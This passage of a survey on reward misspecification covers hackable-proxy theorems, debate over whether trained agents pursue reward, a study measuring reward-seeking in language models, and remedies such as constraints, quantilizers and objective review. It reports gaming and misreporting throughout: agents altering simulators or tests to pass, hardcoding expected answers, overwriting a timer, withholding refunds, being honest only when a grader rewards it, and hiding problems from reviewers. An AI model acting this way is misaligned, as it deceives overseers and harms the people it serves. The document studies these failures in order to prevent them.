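- For every u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worth less than u.
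- The lowest possible level of some omitted attribute is low enough. How low it has to be depends on u.

The proof starts with the set of possible states worth at least u to the person. By compactness, one of these states, s*, has the highest proxy score in the set. Lowering an omitted attribute of s* slightly frees resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state is possible, provided the omitted attribute had room to fall, and its proxy score is higher than that of s*. So the highest proxy scores belong to states worth less than u, and an agent that keeps raising its score must end up in one of them.

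This argument applies to every proxy that rises with the attributes it covers, so choosing different attributes or weights doesn't help if the proxy still leaves something out. Without the compactness condition, disaster is no longer guaranteed, because for at least one proxy the agent can raise the proxy score as far as possible while the true value keeps returning to some fixed level.

Compactness holds if, among other things, each attribute adds less value per unit of resources as it grows. Suppose profit p and service q in the shop compete for staff time, so that p + q ≤ 10. The owner's value is −e^(−p) − e^(−q), but the proxy is profit alone.

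| Lowest possible service | Profit the agent reaches | Owner's value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 10 | −1 |
| −5 | 15 | −148 |
| −10 | 20 | −22,026 |

An owner whose value was p + q would lose nothing, because the agent would gain a point of profit for every point of service it gave up. The damage therefore depends on the owner's diminishing returns as well as on the omission of service from the agent's objective.

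Adding service to the score may not prevent the damage. If the agent maximises p + 0.9q, moving a unit of staff time from service to profit always adds 1 to the score and subtracts 0.9, so the agent still cuts service to the lowest possible level. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since the score leaves nothing out. The result is the same because the weights are fixed, while the owner's priorities change as service gets worse.

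Few real attributes can fall without limit, so "arbitrarily low" is an idealisation. In a more practical version of the result, if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. The harm this does depends on what the agent can do. A shop assistant who ignores service may be rude, but an agent that controls the accounts can also keep customers' refunds.

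### How wrong a weight can be before it matters

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy is hackable if the agent may use any policy, and this applies even when a weight is only slightly wrong.

Skalse and colleagues' argument applies to agents that can pick a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. Suppose two reward functions never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and neither gives every policy the same value. They must then share a best policy and a worst one. An agent can get any expected return in between by following the best policy with some probability and the worst one otherwise. So for any other policy π, each reward function gives some mixture of the two the same value as π. Suppose the mixture follows the best policy with probability 0.6 for the first function and 0.8 for the second. A mixture with probability 0.7 is then better than π by the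 first function and worse by the second, which contradicts the assumption that they never rank a pair in opposite orders. The two probabilities must therefore be equal for every π, so the two functions rank all policies identically.

For agents that choose afresh in each situation, the proof relies on the fact that expected return is linear:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where R is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F is the discounted number of times the policy does so. The theorem holds for any set of policies that contains some policy together with every small variation of it. Restricting the agent to policies that score nearly the best on the proxy, or that are almost free of chance, doesn't avoid the problem, because those sets also contain such neighbourhoods.

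Any error in the relative weights of profit and service can therefore make the agent prefer a worse policy, unless the error leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But the theorem doesn't measure the loss. If an owner's true objective is profit plus 1.1 times service, with profit in thousands of dollars, and the designer sets the weight on service at 0.9, the true score is the proxy score plus 0.2 times service. When the agent switches to a policy with a higher proxy score, the true score can therefore fall by at most 0.2 times the drop in service. In the shop, the wrong weight makes the agent choose the aggressive policy over the careful one, which lowers service by 6 points. The loss can't exceed $1,200 a week, and the actual loss is $600.

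The loss from a wrong weight is at most the error in the weight multiplied by how far the agent can move the term. A more capable agent can usually move the term further, so the same error does more harm. Leaving the term out makes the error as large as the term's correct weight, which may partly explain why Pan and colleagues found more harm from wrong or missing measures than from wrong weights.

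A hackable reward does not guarantee hacking, because training may never reach the policies that the proxy and the true objective rank in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true objective.

### From bad outcomes to catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed consequentialist objective tends to cause a catastrophe. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

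Marklund and colleagues compare an unskilled robot with a highly skilled one that has the wrong objective. The first, which runs on a randomly initialised, untrained network, falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but safe. The second is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen reward function. It rearranges the world to suit that function, and the result probably looks nothing like the world people want. The untrained robot does far better by human standards because it lacks the skill to change the world that much. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V, set between the values of these two outcomes.

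They then ask how much the designer has to tell the agent to keep it above that threshold. Let v be the typical value from maximising a random reward function, with an allowance for its variation, and let p be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The proxy must then contain at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

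bits of information about what people want.

The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because that outcome may be unattainable, so the agent needs a long list of alternatives. If each safe outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the agent must go through a million on average to find one it can bring about.

One example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Its score improves, but a catastrophic blackout becomes much more likely. An incompetent agent would have trouble getting any change accepted.

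| Assumption | How practice can differ |
|---|---|
| The reward scores only outcomes | Developers also train models to imitate people's actions |
| The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment | Developers can correct the reward as they see what the agent does |
| The agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for the proxy | Training usually stops earlier, and agents make mistakes |
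| The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another | Someone who dislikes one blackout probably dislikes others |
| What people want is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable | People often want things partly because they know how to get them |

Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. They group similar outcomes, so that a judgment about one applies to its whole group. They expect the amount of information required to stay very large, because the agent may be unable to bring about any outcome in a given group.

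The amount of information required depends on numbers nobody has measured. With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to provide. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of outcomes. But specifying an exact outcome takes far more information than identifying any one of many acceptable outcomes. If one in a million possible outcomes is safe, about 20 bits are enough to identify a safe one. The total is impractically large only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. They may be, since most conceivable arrangements of the world would be useless to people, but the theorem can't establish that.

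The theorem also assumes the gap between the untrained robot and the superintelligent one. It shows how much information the designer needs given that gap. The claim that competence causes the danger depends heavily on this assumption.

### Harmless errors and limited optimisation

Experience so far gives some reason to doubt that misspecification usually ends badly. In Pan and colleagues' main tests, four of the nine proxies did no damage. Marklund and colleagues concede that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective. Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

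Fixing an objective afterwards requires someone to notice the problem while it is still small. This was easy with the boat, which could be seen going round in circles on a screen. In the merging task, the harmful behaviour did not appear in smaller networks, so a designer who tested a small network and then deployed a large one would have discovered it only after deployment. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can rule out any failure that has been identified, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

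A second reason for doubt is that real agents don't optimise perfectly, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent approaches the highest possible proxy score and Marklund and colleagues' agent knows its environment completely. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a suitably limited agent does better than an uninformed one even when its proxy contains very little information, so limiting optimisation is one possible remedy. But Pan and colleagues' agents were ordinary learners of modest size, and they still found harmful strategies. Imperfect optimisation therefore limits the harm but doesn't guarantee an acceptable result.

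More capable models don't always behave worse, either. In the simulated vending businesses, GPT-5.5 made more money than Claude Opus 4.7 while treating customers and suppliers more honestly. A model's training also affects which of the available strategies it uses.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

The theorems about omitted attributes and catastrophe assume that the agent tries to maximise the proxy. Alex Turner, who helped devise the side-effect penalty based on auxiliary goals, disputes this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. In the shop, such an agent would rather falsify its recorded profit than earn unrecorded money.

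Turner argues that reward during training strengthens whatever computations came before it, much as a treat strengthens a dog's habit. An agent that gets a reward after selling goods may therefore learn to sell goods without caring about the reward. He also argues that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, so it has no desire for reward that training could strengthen. By the time the agent could understand what reward is, it would already have other goals. He limits the claim to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to the rewards it receives and don't build a model of the environment.

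Language models often cheat on tests. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that this does not contradict his view, because the models are exploiting badly specified tasks. A model that writes the expected answers directly into its code has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but it may not be pursuing the reward signal itself. He cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

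Turner also withdraws part of his original argument. Language models read about reward, and about agents that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. A model could therefore think early on about how to get reward, and training could strengthen that habit. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts they will not arise spontaneously.

One reader replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 aim to "solve the task", and that what counts as solving it is closer to the reward than to what people intend. The reader argued that if this tendency grows, it could make reinforcement learning dangerous for much the same reasons as aiming purely for reward would. Another reader mentioned a model that was supposed to make a function run faster but instead overwrote the timer so that it read zero. Whether this counts as reward tampering depends on whether the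 timer is part of the reward function or one of its inputs, like a camera.

People also disagree about how many learning methods Turner's argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern thinks a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go, is a natural example. It searches ahead for moves that lead to a win, so its score influences its choices directly as well as shaping its habits.

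If Turner is right, the theorems are a more reliable guide to where training pushes an agent than to what it will do after training. That makes a sudden grab for the reward signal less likely. But an agent that has learned to withhold refunds still harms the shop's customers, whether it is pursuing reward, pursuing profit or following a habit. The reason for an agent's behavior matters more when conditions change. An agent that has learned honest habits might keep them when nobody is scoring it, but one that is honest only because it expects a reward has no reason to continue.

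### Measuring reward-seeking in language models

Wang and colleagues expect reward hacking in language models to get worse as the models improve. A reward model learns from ordinary answers, so its scores are least reliable for unusual ones. Strong training pushes a language model towards unusual answers that score well. They describe models first adding superficial features such as length, then inventing plausible reasoning and exploiting a judge's biases, and finally changing the tests or tools that produce the score. The later stages need skills that a weak model lacks. This hypothesis fits many examples, but testing it directly requires a way to measure what a model is optimizing for.

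Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, have developed a measure of reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as basing behaviour on what the model believes its grader rewards. Because a model may distrust a claim about the grader in its instructions, the researchers train it further on invented papers, news articles and textbooks written as if the claim were true.

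They make two copies of the same model. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and an authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then compare how often each copy uses comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the authority prefers them.

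If one copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the other 30%, for example, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. It matters that the grader is set against an authority, because a model that believed only that the grader liked comprehensions might use them on the assumption that users liked them too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training progressed. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed near zero. So the model was becoming more sensitive to graders in particular.

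The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish its task without it. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Late in training, the model's honest behavior depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A high score on an honesty test may therefore show only that the model thought the test rewarded honesty.

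The researchers tested the method on models whose dispositions they already had some evidence about. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, which raised its average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less strongly. The researchers also trained three models to please one authority each, and the method consistently identified the correct authority on short programming tasks.

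These results weaken the practical reassurance that some readers might take from Turner's argument, because a model with a different main goal may still stop being honest when it believes the grader prefers results. They don't refute his claim, which is about the model's primary goal. The measure tests whether beliefs about the grader change what the model does, so a model that follows the grader to protect some other goal is also classed as reward-seeking.

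The study also can't separate the effects of ability and experience with graders. A model late in training is more capable, but it has also had many more chances to learn what graders reward. To find out which matters more, researchers would have to compare models of different ability after similar amounts of the same training. And because the tests used o3 before its safety training, they don't establish how the released model behaves.

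## Ways to repair or contain a wrong objective

Designers can limit the damage an imperfect objective does. The methods for doing so need different inputs, and the quality of its input limits how well each method works.

| Remedy | What the designer supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | A limit on something measurable | A policy that respects the limit, sometimes only on average |
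| Inverse reward design | The written reward and the setting it was written for | A range of objectives the designer may have meant |
| Learning from preferences | Somebody's choices between examples | Estimated weights |
| Revision during use | Repeated judgments of the results | A new objective after each judgment |
| Quantilizers and closeness penalties | A trusted policy | A policy that scores higher than the trusted one without moving far from it |
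| Institutional review | The formula and its weights, in writing | Approval, changes or refusal |

### Limits in place of weights

The shop's owner set a minimum level of service without putting a price on it, and a constrained Markov decision process can express that minimum directly. In this kind of reinforcement learning problem, the agent maximises its expected return, but only among policies that keep the expected total of some other quantity within a limit.

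If the designer requires service of at least 5 every week, the agent picks the middle policy. But constrained decision processes usually limit an average. If only mean service must be at least 5, the agent earns more with the earlier mixture of careful and aggressive weeks, in which service is poor two weeks out of three.

Learning algorithms generally need one number to maximise, so designers often turn the limit into a weight that adjusts itself. This weight is a Lagrange multiplier, like the price on Markowitz's minimum return. The agent maximises

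profit + w × (service − 5),

and after each week the algorithm updates the weight:

new w = old w + η × (5 − service),

where η sets the size of the adjustment and w can't fall below zero. Poor service raises the weight, and service better than required lowers it. With η = 0.1 and a starting weight of 0.7, an agent that always picks the highest scorer behaves as follows. (The scores leave out the −5w that all three policies share.)

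| Week | w | Careful | Middle | Aggressive | Choice | Next w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 10.3 | 9.5 | 12.1 | Aggressive | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 12.1 | 10.5 | 12.7 | Aggressive | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 13.3 | Careful | 0.7 |

In week 4 the weight returns to 0.7 and the cycle repeats. The algorithm runs one careful week for every two aggressive ones, which satisfies the constraint as written. It never selects the middle policy because no service weight makes that policy score highest.

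The designer can fix this by instead limiting the share of weeks with service below 5. Suppose the limit is zero. The aggressive policy now scores 10 − w and the middle policy scores 6. The weight w rises until it passes 4 and the agent switches to the middle policy. The violations then stop, so the weight stops rising. If the designer allows bad service in 1% of weeks, the agent can use the aggressive policy that often and earn $6,040 on average.

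With a multiplier, the designer does not have to guess a weight. But the multiplier adjusts in response to violations, so some customers receive bad service in the meantime, which is acceptable in a simulator but less so in a live shop. If no policy can meet the limit, the weight keeps growing. The method also enforces only what the designer measures, so a limit on refund requests would still encourage the agent to make refunds hard to request. *Correlated Proxies* makes the general objection that constrained learning shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and weights.

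Developers could train a language model this way by maximising predicted helpfulness while keeping average predicted harm under a limit. The shop's problem would return, since thousands of harmless answers to easy questions could offset a few dangerous ones. Limiting the share of answers above some level of harm would avoid this, if the model that predicts harm is accurate. The *GDPO* experiments use a related idea, rewarding brevity only when an answer is correct.

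### Treating the written reward as evidence

A constraint helps with outcomes the designer has thought of. For outcomes she has not considered, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what she wants and interprets it in light of the setting she had in mind when she wrote it.

They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in that setting. Let V be the true value, under some candidate objective, of the behaviour that a written reward produces there. The probability that the designer writes that reward is proportional to

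e^(βV),

where β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the probability of each candidate objective.

Suppose the shop's agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the owner caring only about profit and 50% to her also counting every withheld refund as a $200 loss. The designer chose "profit" over "profit minus a penalty for withheld refunds" as the agent's objective. The agent should interpret that choice according to where the designer tested the objective.

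| Simulator the designer used | Probability that the owner cares about refunds | Expected gain from withholding a $50 refund |
|---|---|---|
| The card company pays all refunds automatically | 50% | −$50 |
| The agent decides whether to pay | 6% | $38 |

In the simulator with automatic refunds, both rewards produce the same behaviour, so the designer's choice between them is no evidence about whether the owner cares about refunds. In the other simulator, "profit" makes the agent withhold a $50 refund, which is worth $50 to an owner who cares only about profit and −$150 to one who cares about refunds. With β = 0.02 per dollar, the designer would write "profit" 73% of the time for the profit-only owner and 5% of the time for the other, which lowers the probability that the owner cares about refunds from 50% to 6%. The agent should therefore pay the refund if refunds were automatic in the simulator,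 and withhold it if the designer apparently saw the consequences and accepted them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer's reward favours dirt over grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but 5% of the test map is lava, which the reward wasn't designed to handle. In the simplest version the robot can recognise lava, but any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot can't rely on the weight it was given. In harder versions the robot has no lava detector and instead receives 50 numerical readings for each square.

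Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, both in the simple version of the experiment and when the designer's reward was a formula applied directly to the readings. With every method, robots entered lava much more often when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

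A variation of the experiment tested for reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but in the test some squares registered as grass on one sensor and as a target on the other. The robot that took its reward function literally went to those squares. The other robot could not determine which sensor its designer had meant to rely on, so it went to a square that both sensors identified as a target.

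An agent that knows which objectives are possible still needs a rule for choosing what to do. If it maximises the average over them, it behaves exactly like an agent with one fixed, averaged objective. The robot instead sampled possible objectives and chose the route with the best worst-case result across the sample. This made it cautious about what the designer wants. Thornley and MacAskill propose a different protection, which is to make the agent risk-averse about its own resources.

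Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another. An arbitrary choice of this point can decide what the robot does. If the designer assigns zero to one of two actions, the robot picks that action unless the other is better under every possible objective. In an initial comparison, the robot did best when zero was the average of what it had met in training, but this may not hold elsewhere because the test map was similar to the training map.

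The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. A similarly cautious shop agent might turn down a profitable new product because nobody had mentioned it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask the designer in such cases. They also list technical limits: the inference requires solving many planning problems, the true reward has to be close to a weighted sum of features the agent can observe, and the model of the designer doesn't allow for systematic mistakes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the condition on the true reward and requires only that the agent can apply Bayes' rule to the possibilities.

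In the refund example, a designer who failed to notice that her simulated agent was withholding refunds would mislead the real agent, because it would take her silence as approval. The method protects against situations she never saw but does little about errors she overlooked in the simulation.

### Learning the weights from choices

Asking the owner to choose between examples avoids relying on a designer's formula. A common method assumes that she prefers policy A to policy B with probability

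1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))),

and then finds the weights that make her actual answers most likely.

The shop's owner would say she prefers the middle policy to the careful one, and the careful policy to the aggressive one. With the weight on profit fixed at 1, the first preference requires a service weight below 0.5 and the second requires one above 1, so no positive weights on profit and service fit both.

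A program that may also use negative weights does find a fit. With −1 on profit and −0.75 on service, the middle policy scores −9.75, the careful policy −10.75 and the aggressive policy −12.25, which matches her ranking. But these weights penalize profit and service, both of which she wants, so an agent using them would close the shop to score 0.

Asking the owner one more question, whether she prefers the middle policy to closing the shop, would reveal the problem. If she says yes, no weights on profit and service, positive or negative, fit all her answers, so the designer knows that the formula lacks a term. Adding a penalty for weeks with service below 5 fixes this. With profit weighted at 1 and no reward for service beyond the threshold, any penalty above 6 reproduces her ranking.

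Asking people to choose between examples can reveal that the objective's formula has the wrong form, but only if the designer checks how well the weights fit those choices and includes options outside the usual range. The choices also have the common weaknesses of human feedback, such as a bias towards flattery and the confusion of means with ends.

### Revising the objective during use

The theorem that an agent can ruin whatever its score omits assumes a fixed score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who replaces the score at regular intervals, based on how the agent has distributed resources. They report that this can benefit the person, at least in theory, even if the agent improves its score in the most harmful way available.

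In the recommender example, where the score covers only advertising revenue and engagement, the system can pass through the best possible state on its way to a worse one. A designer who checks at that point can stop the system or put diversity and well-being into its score before they fall any further, without ever having to include all four attributes at once.

But the designer has to notice that diversity and well-being are falling, and she may have left them out of the objective because they are hard to measure. Rough estimates, for instance from interviewing a few users, are enough because she only needs to know what has become scarce.

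The checks must also come often enough to catch sudden failures. If a city reviewed its traffic system once a year, a blocked slip road like the one in Pan and colleagues' simulation could leave commuters stuck for months. Changing an agent's objective also usually lowers its score on the current objective, so a very capable agent that maximises that score and understands the review has a reason to hide what the reviewer is looking for.

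### Choosing at random among good options

Other remedies leave the objective as it is and restrict how far the agent pursues it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. The designer supplies a distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take and how often they would take them. The agent ranks these by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so if q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

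This limits harm that the score doesn't measure. A q-quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the people it copies. Let D(a) be how often people take action a, and h(a) the unmeasured harm it does, which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most

Σ (D(a)/q) × h(a) = k/q,

where k is the average harm people do. If human traders have a one in a million chance of causing a market crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a one in 100,000 chance. No such bound holds for an agent that simply maximises profit, which would cause the crash whenever doing so paid best.

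The result depends heavily on whom the agent copies. Suppose the shop's agent ranks policies by profit alone and copies human managers.

| How often managers use the careful, middle and aggressive policies | Quantilizer with q = 0.4 | Quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | Middle 75% of the time, aggressive 25% | Always aggressive |
| 60%, 40%, never | Always middle | Always middle |

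If one manager in ten follows the aggressive policy, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 behaves exactly like a maximiser. The guarantee still holds, but it allows ten times the managers' average harm, which in this case is the maximum possible harm. If no manager follows the aggressive policy, the quantilizer can't follow it either.

Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer's guarantee requires an upper limit on the benefits that the score leaves out. Without that limit, managers might do large unmeasured harm and equally large unmeasured good, so their average looks harmless, and a quantilizer could keep the harmful actions and drop the good ones. Only plain imitation of the managers then has any guarantee. If the unmeasured harm has an upper limit but the unmeasured benefits do not, either imitation or full maximisation gives a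 better guarantee than a quantilizer.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks, using recordings of people playing. Each agent saw a flawed score, and Carey measured its true performance.

| Task | Flawed score | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't go to the finish | Somewhat worse |
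| Make a one-legged robot hop | How far it leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with q = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
| Play video pinball without a known trick | Points in the game | Used the trick, trapping the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the maximiser on all three tasks, although the theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. Carey's abstract describes this as outperforming the baselines, but imitation is also a baseline, and the quantilizers clearly beat it only in the hopping task. A designer could therefore have avoided most of the damage just by copying people and ignoring the score. *When to use quantilization* similarly concludes from the mathematics that quantilizing is worthwhile if some fairly common actions are much better than average, and that imitation is best otherwise.

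Repeated choices weaken the protection further, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. An agent that draws from the top 10% separately on each of ten days can follow a particular ten-day plan up to 10¹⁰ times as often as a person would. The designer can restore the bound by having the agent choose a policy for the whole period at once, but then the available recordings must include whole periods of good behaviour.

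### Staying close to a trusted policy

A related approach lets the agent move away from a trusted policy but penalizes it according to how far it moves. The drift penalty used to train language models is one example. *Correlated Proxies* derives a version with a guarantee.

The guarantee uses three quantities. The correlation r says how closely the proxy and the true reward move together while the agent follows the trusted policy. The gain x is how much a new policy improves the proxy, measured in standard deviations. The distance D compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. If μ is a frequency under the new policy and μ₀ the same frequency under the trusted one,

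D = Σ μ²/μ₀ − 1.

The true reward then improves by at least

(x − √((1 − r²)D)) / r

standard deviations. For r = 0.8 and x = 1, this is a gain of at least 0.19 when D is 2. When D is 4, the same formula allows a loss of up to 0.25. If managers follow the shop's three policies 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, switching entirely to the middle policy gives D = 2.3 and switching entirely to the aggressive one gives D = 9. The formula doesn't cover policies that do something the trusted policy never does.

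To apply this, the designer trains the agent on the proxy minus a multiple of √D. The distance includes differences in the situations the agent reaches as well as in its actions, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent that gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in dosing would be small in this case, but a penalty based on how often the patient reaches each glucose level would be larger.

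The researchers trained agents on flawed proxies in five simulations and scored them by the true reward. Higher scores are better.

| Simulation | Trusted policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions (the kind used for language models) | Penalty on √D | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
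| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

(Here the true reward in the insulin simulation is the patient's health and the proxy favours saving money, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' arrangement. For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and the two penalties differ only in how steeply they rise.)

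Every agent did far worse than the trusted policy without a penalty, and better than it with a penalty on √D. In the pandemic simulation, however, the penalized agent achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. The penalty keeps an agent near the trusted policy, so if that policy is mediocre, it also keeps the agent away from much better ones.

These results also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the table reports each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A designer who has to rely on a proxy can't do that. The theory gives a formula for the strength, but the formula depends on r, which the designer has to estimate by having people judge a sample of the trusted policy's behaviour. A rough estimate may be enough, since the penalty on √D worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

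Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that this guarantee is weak against the worst possible true reward. They train the agent against that worst case directly. For each policy, they calculate which reward function with the assumed correlation would make it look worst, and they improve the policy against that function. The resulting lower bound on the true gain is

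r × x − √(1 − r²) × √(D − x²).

With r = 0.8, x = 1 and D = 2, the new bound is 0.20, hardly better than the older bound of 0.19. The difference is larger when the correlation is weak. With r = 0.3 and the same x and D, the older bound allows a loss of 1.16 and the new one a loss of 0.65. For any policy that improves the proxy, both bounds turn positive at the same point, when x exceeds √((1 − r²)D), so the newer method doesn't certify any policy that the older one would miss. Training with the newer method can still produce a different policy.

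In five environments, their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with the older penalty, though this is a limited test because they were trained for that. More usefully, their average results were also higher and less variable over a wide range of correlations. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and outputs the weights under which the policy would do worst. A shop owner could see from these weights that the policy does badly if late deliveries matter, and say whether they do.

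### Reviewing reward functions as policy documents

People can also look for errors before the agent runs. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose that financial firms give a reward function the same review, approval and version control as any other document that sets risk policy. They argue that the reward function expresses the firm's intentions mathematically, and that the agent follows it even if it conflicts with the firm's written policy.

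Their most detailed example is an agent that approves or declines payments. Its objective consists of two costs, the loss from approving a fraudulent payment and the harm from declining a legitimate one. An agent that minimises expected cost declines a payment when the probability of fraud is above

cost of a wrong decline / (cost of a wrong decline + cost of a missed fraud).

Suppose a missed fraud costs a firm $500 and the firm sets the cost of a wrongly declined payment at $5. The agent then declines every payment with more than a 1% chance of being fraudulent. If the real cost of a wrong decline is $50 because angry customers leave, the threshold should be 9%. The firm may not notice the error, because its accounts show fraud losses but mostly omit lost customers, and the agent with the wrong threshold would look better in a report on the share of fraud caught.

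Aldridge and Krawciw would require the firm to write down both costs and have people outside the team responsible for the model's accuracy approve them. Reviewers would also check whether wrong declines fall more heavily on legally protected groups, since an agent can reduce fraud losses by turning away more honest customers from some neighbourhoods. The firm would keep a separate record of changes to the costs and repeat the review every time it retrained the agent.

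Few firms seem to do anything like this. Of 100 large American money managers, 75 disclosed in regulatory filings that they used AI, and 24 of those reported a formal policy for governing it. In an informal LinkedIn poll in May 2026, 88% of finance professionals reported no working governance framework for AI agents, though the respondents were self-selected. Neither figure measures how well governance works.

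Aldridge and Krawciw also tested an automatic monitor on invented trading data. After 300 periods, the simulated agent began reacting six times as strongly to trading costs. The monitor raised an alarm 7 periods later if it could rerun the agent's decisions with different costs, and 55 periods later if it could only observe them. The monitor only detects departures from approved behaviour, so if the firm approved the wrong costs at the start, the agent can go on doing harm without setting off the alarm. Aldridge and Krawciw acknowledge this and use it to argue for reviewing the objective before deployment.

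Checking an objective is harder than checking performance, as *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) unintentionally illustrates. The paper lists a mismatch between the specified objective and the organisation's real one among the risks that validators should examine. In its case study, an agent manages a portfolio by maximising return minus 3.5 times variance. Dixon then validates this objective by scoring the agent on the same formula, which can't show whether the formula matches what the organisation wants. The agent scores 0.142 and beats every alternative, including a portfolio that holds equal amounts of each asset, which scores 0.113.

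That result shows that the agent maximises its formula well, but not that 3.5 is the right weight. According to Dixon's figures, the equal portfolio had a higher mean return than the agent's, about 22% a year compared with 18%, but also a higher variance. With both portfolios held fixed, the equal one scores higher for any weight below about 2. Performance data cannot show how much risk the investors accept, so a reviewer would have to ask them.

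There is little direct evidence that review catches errors in objectives. Aldridge and Krawciw support their framework with simulations and accounts of real failures, but these don't measure how many faulty reward functions a review would have stopped. The best indirect evidence comes from Knox and colleagues, who used eight checks, requiring little more than arithmetic, to find serious flaws in published reward functions for driving. Those functions had already passed academic peer review, so reviewers evidently need to do more than read the formula. They need specific questions, such as whether it scores a crash higher than staying parked.

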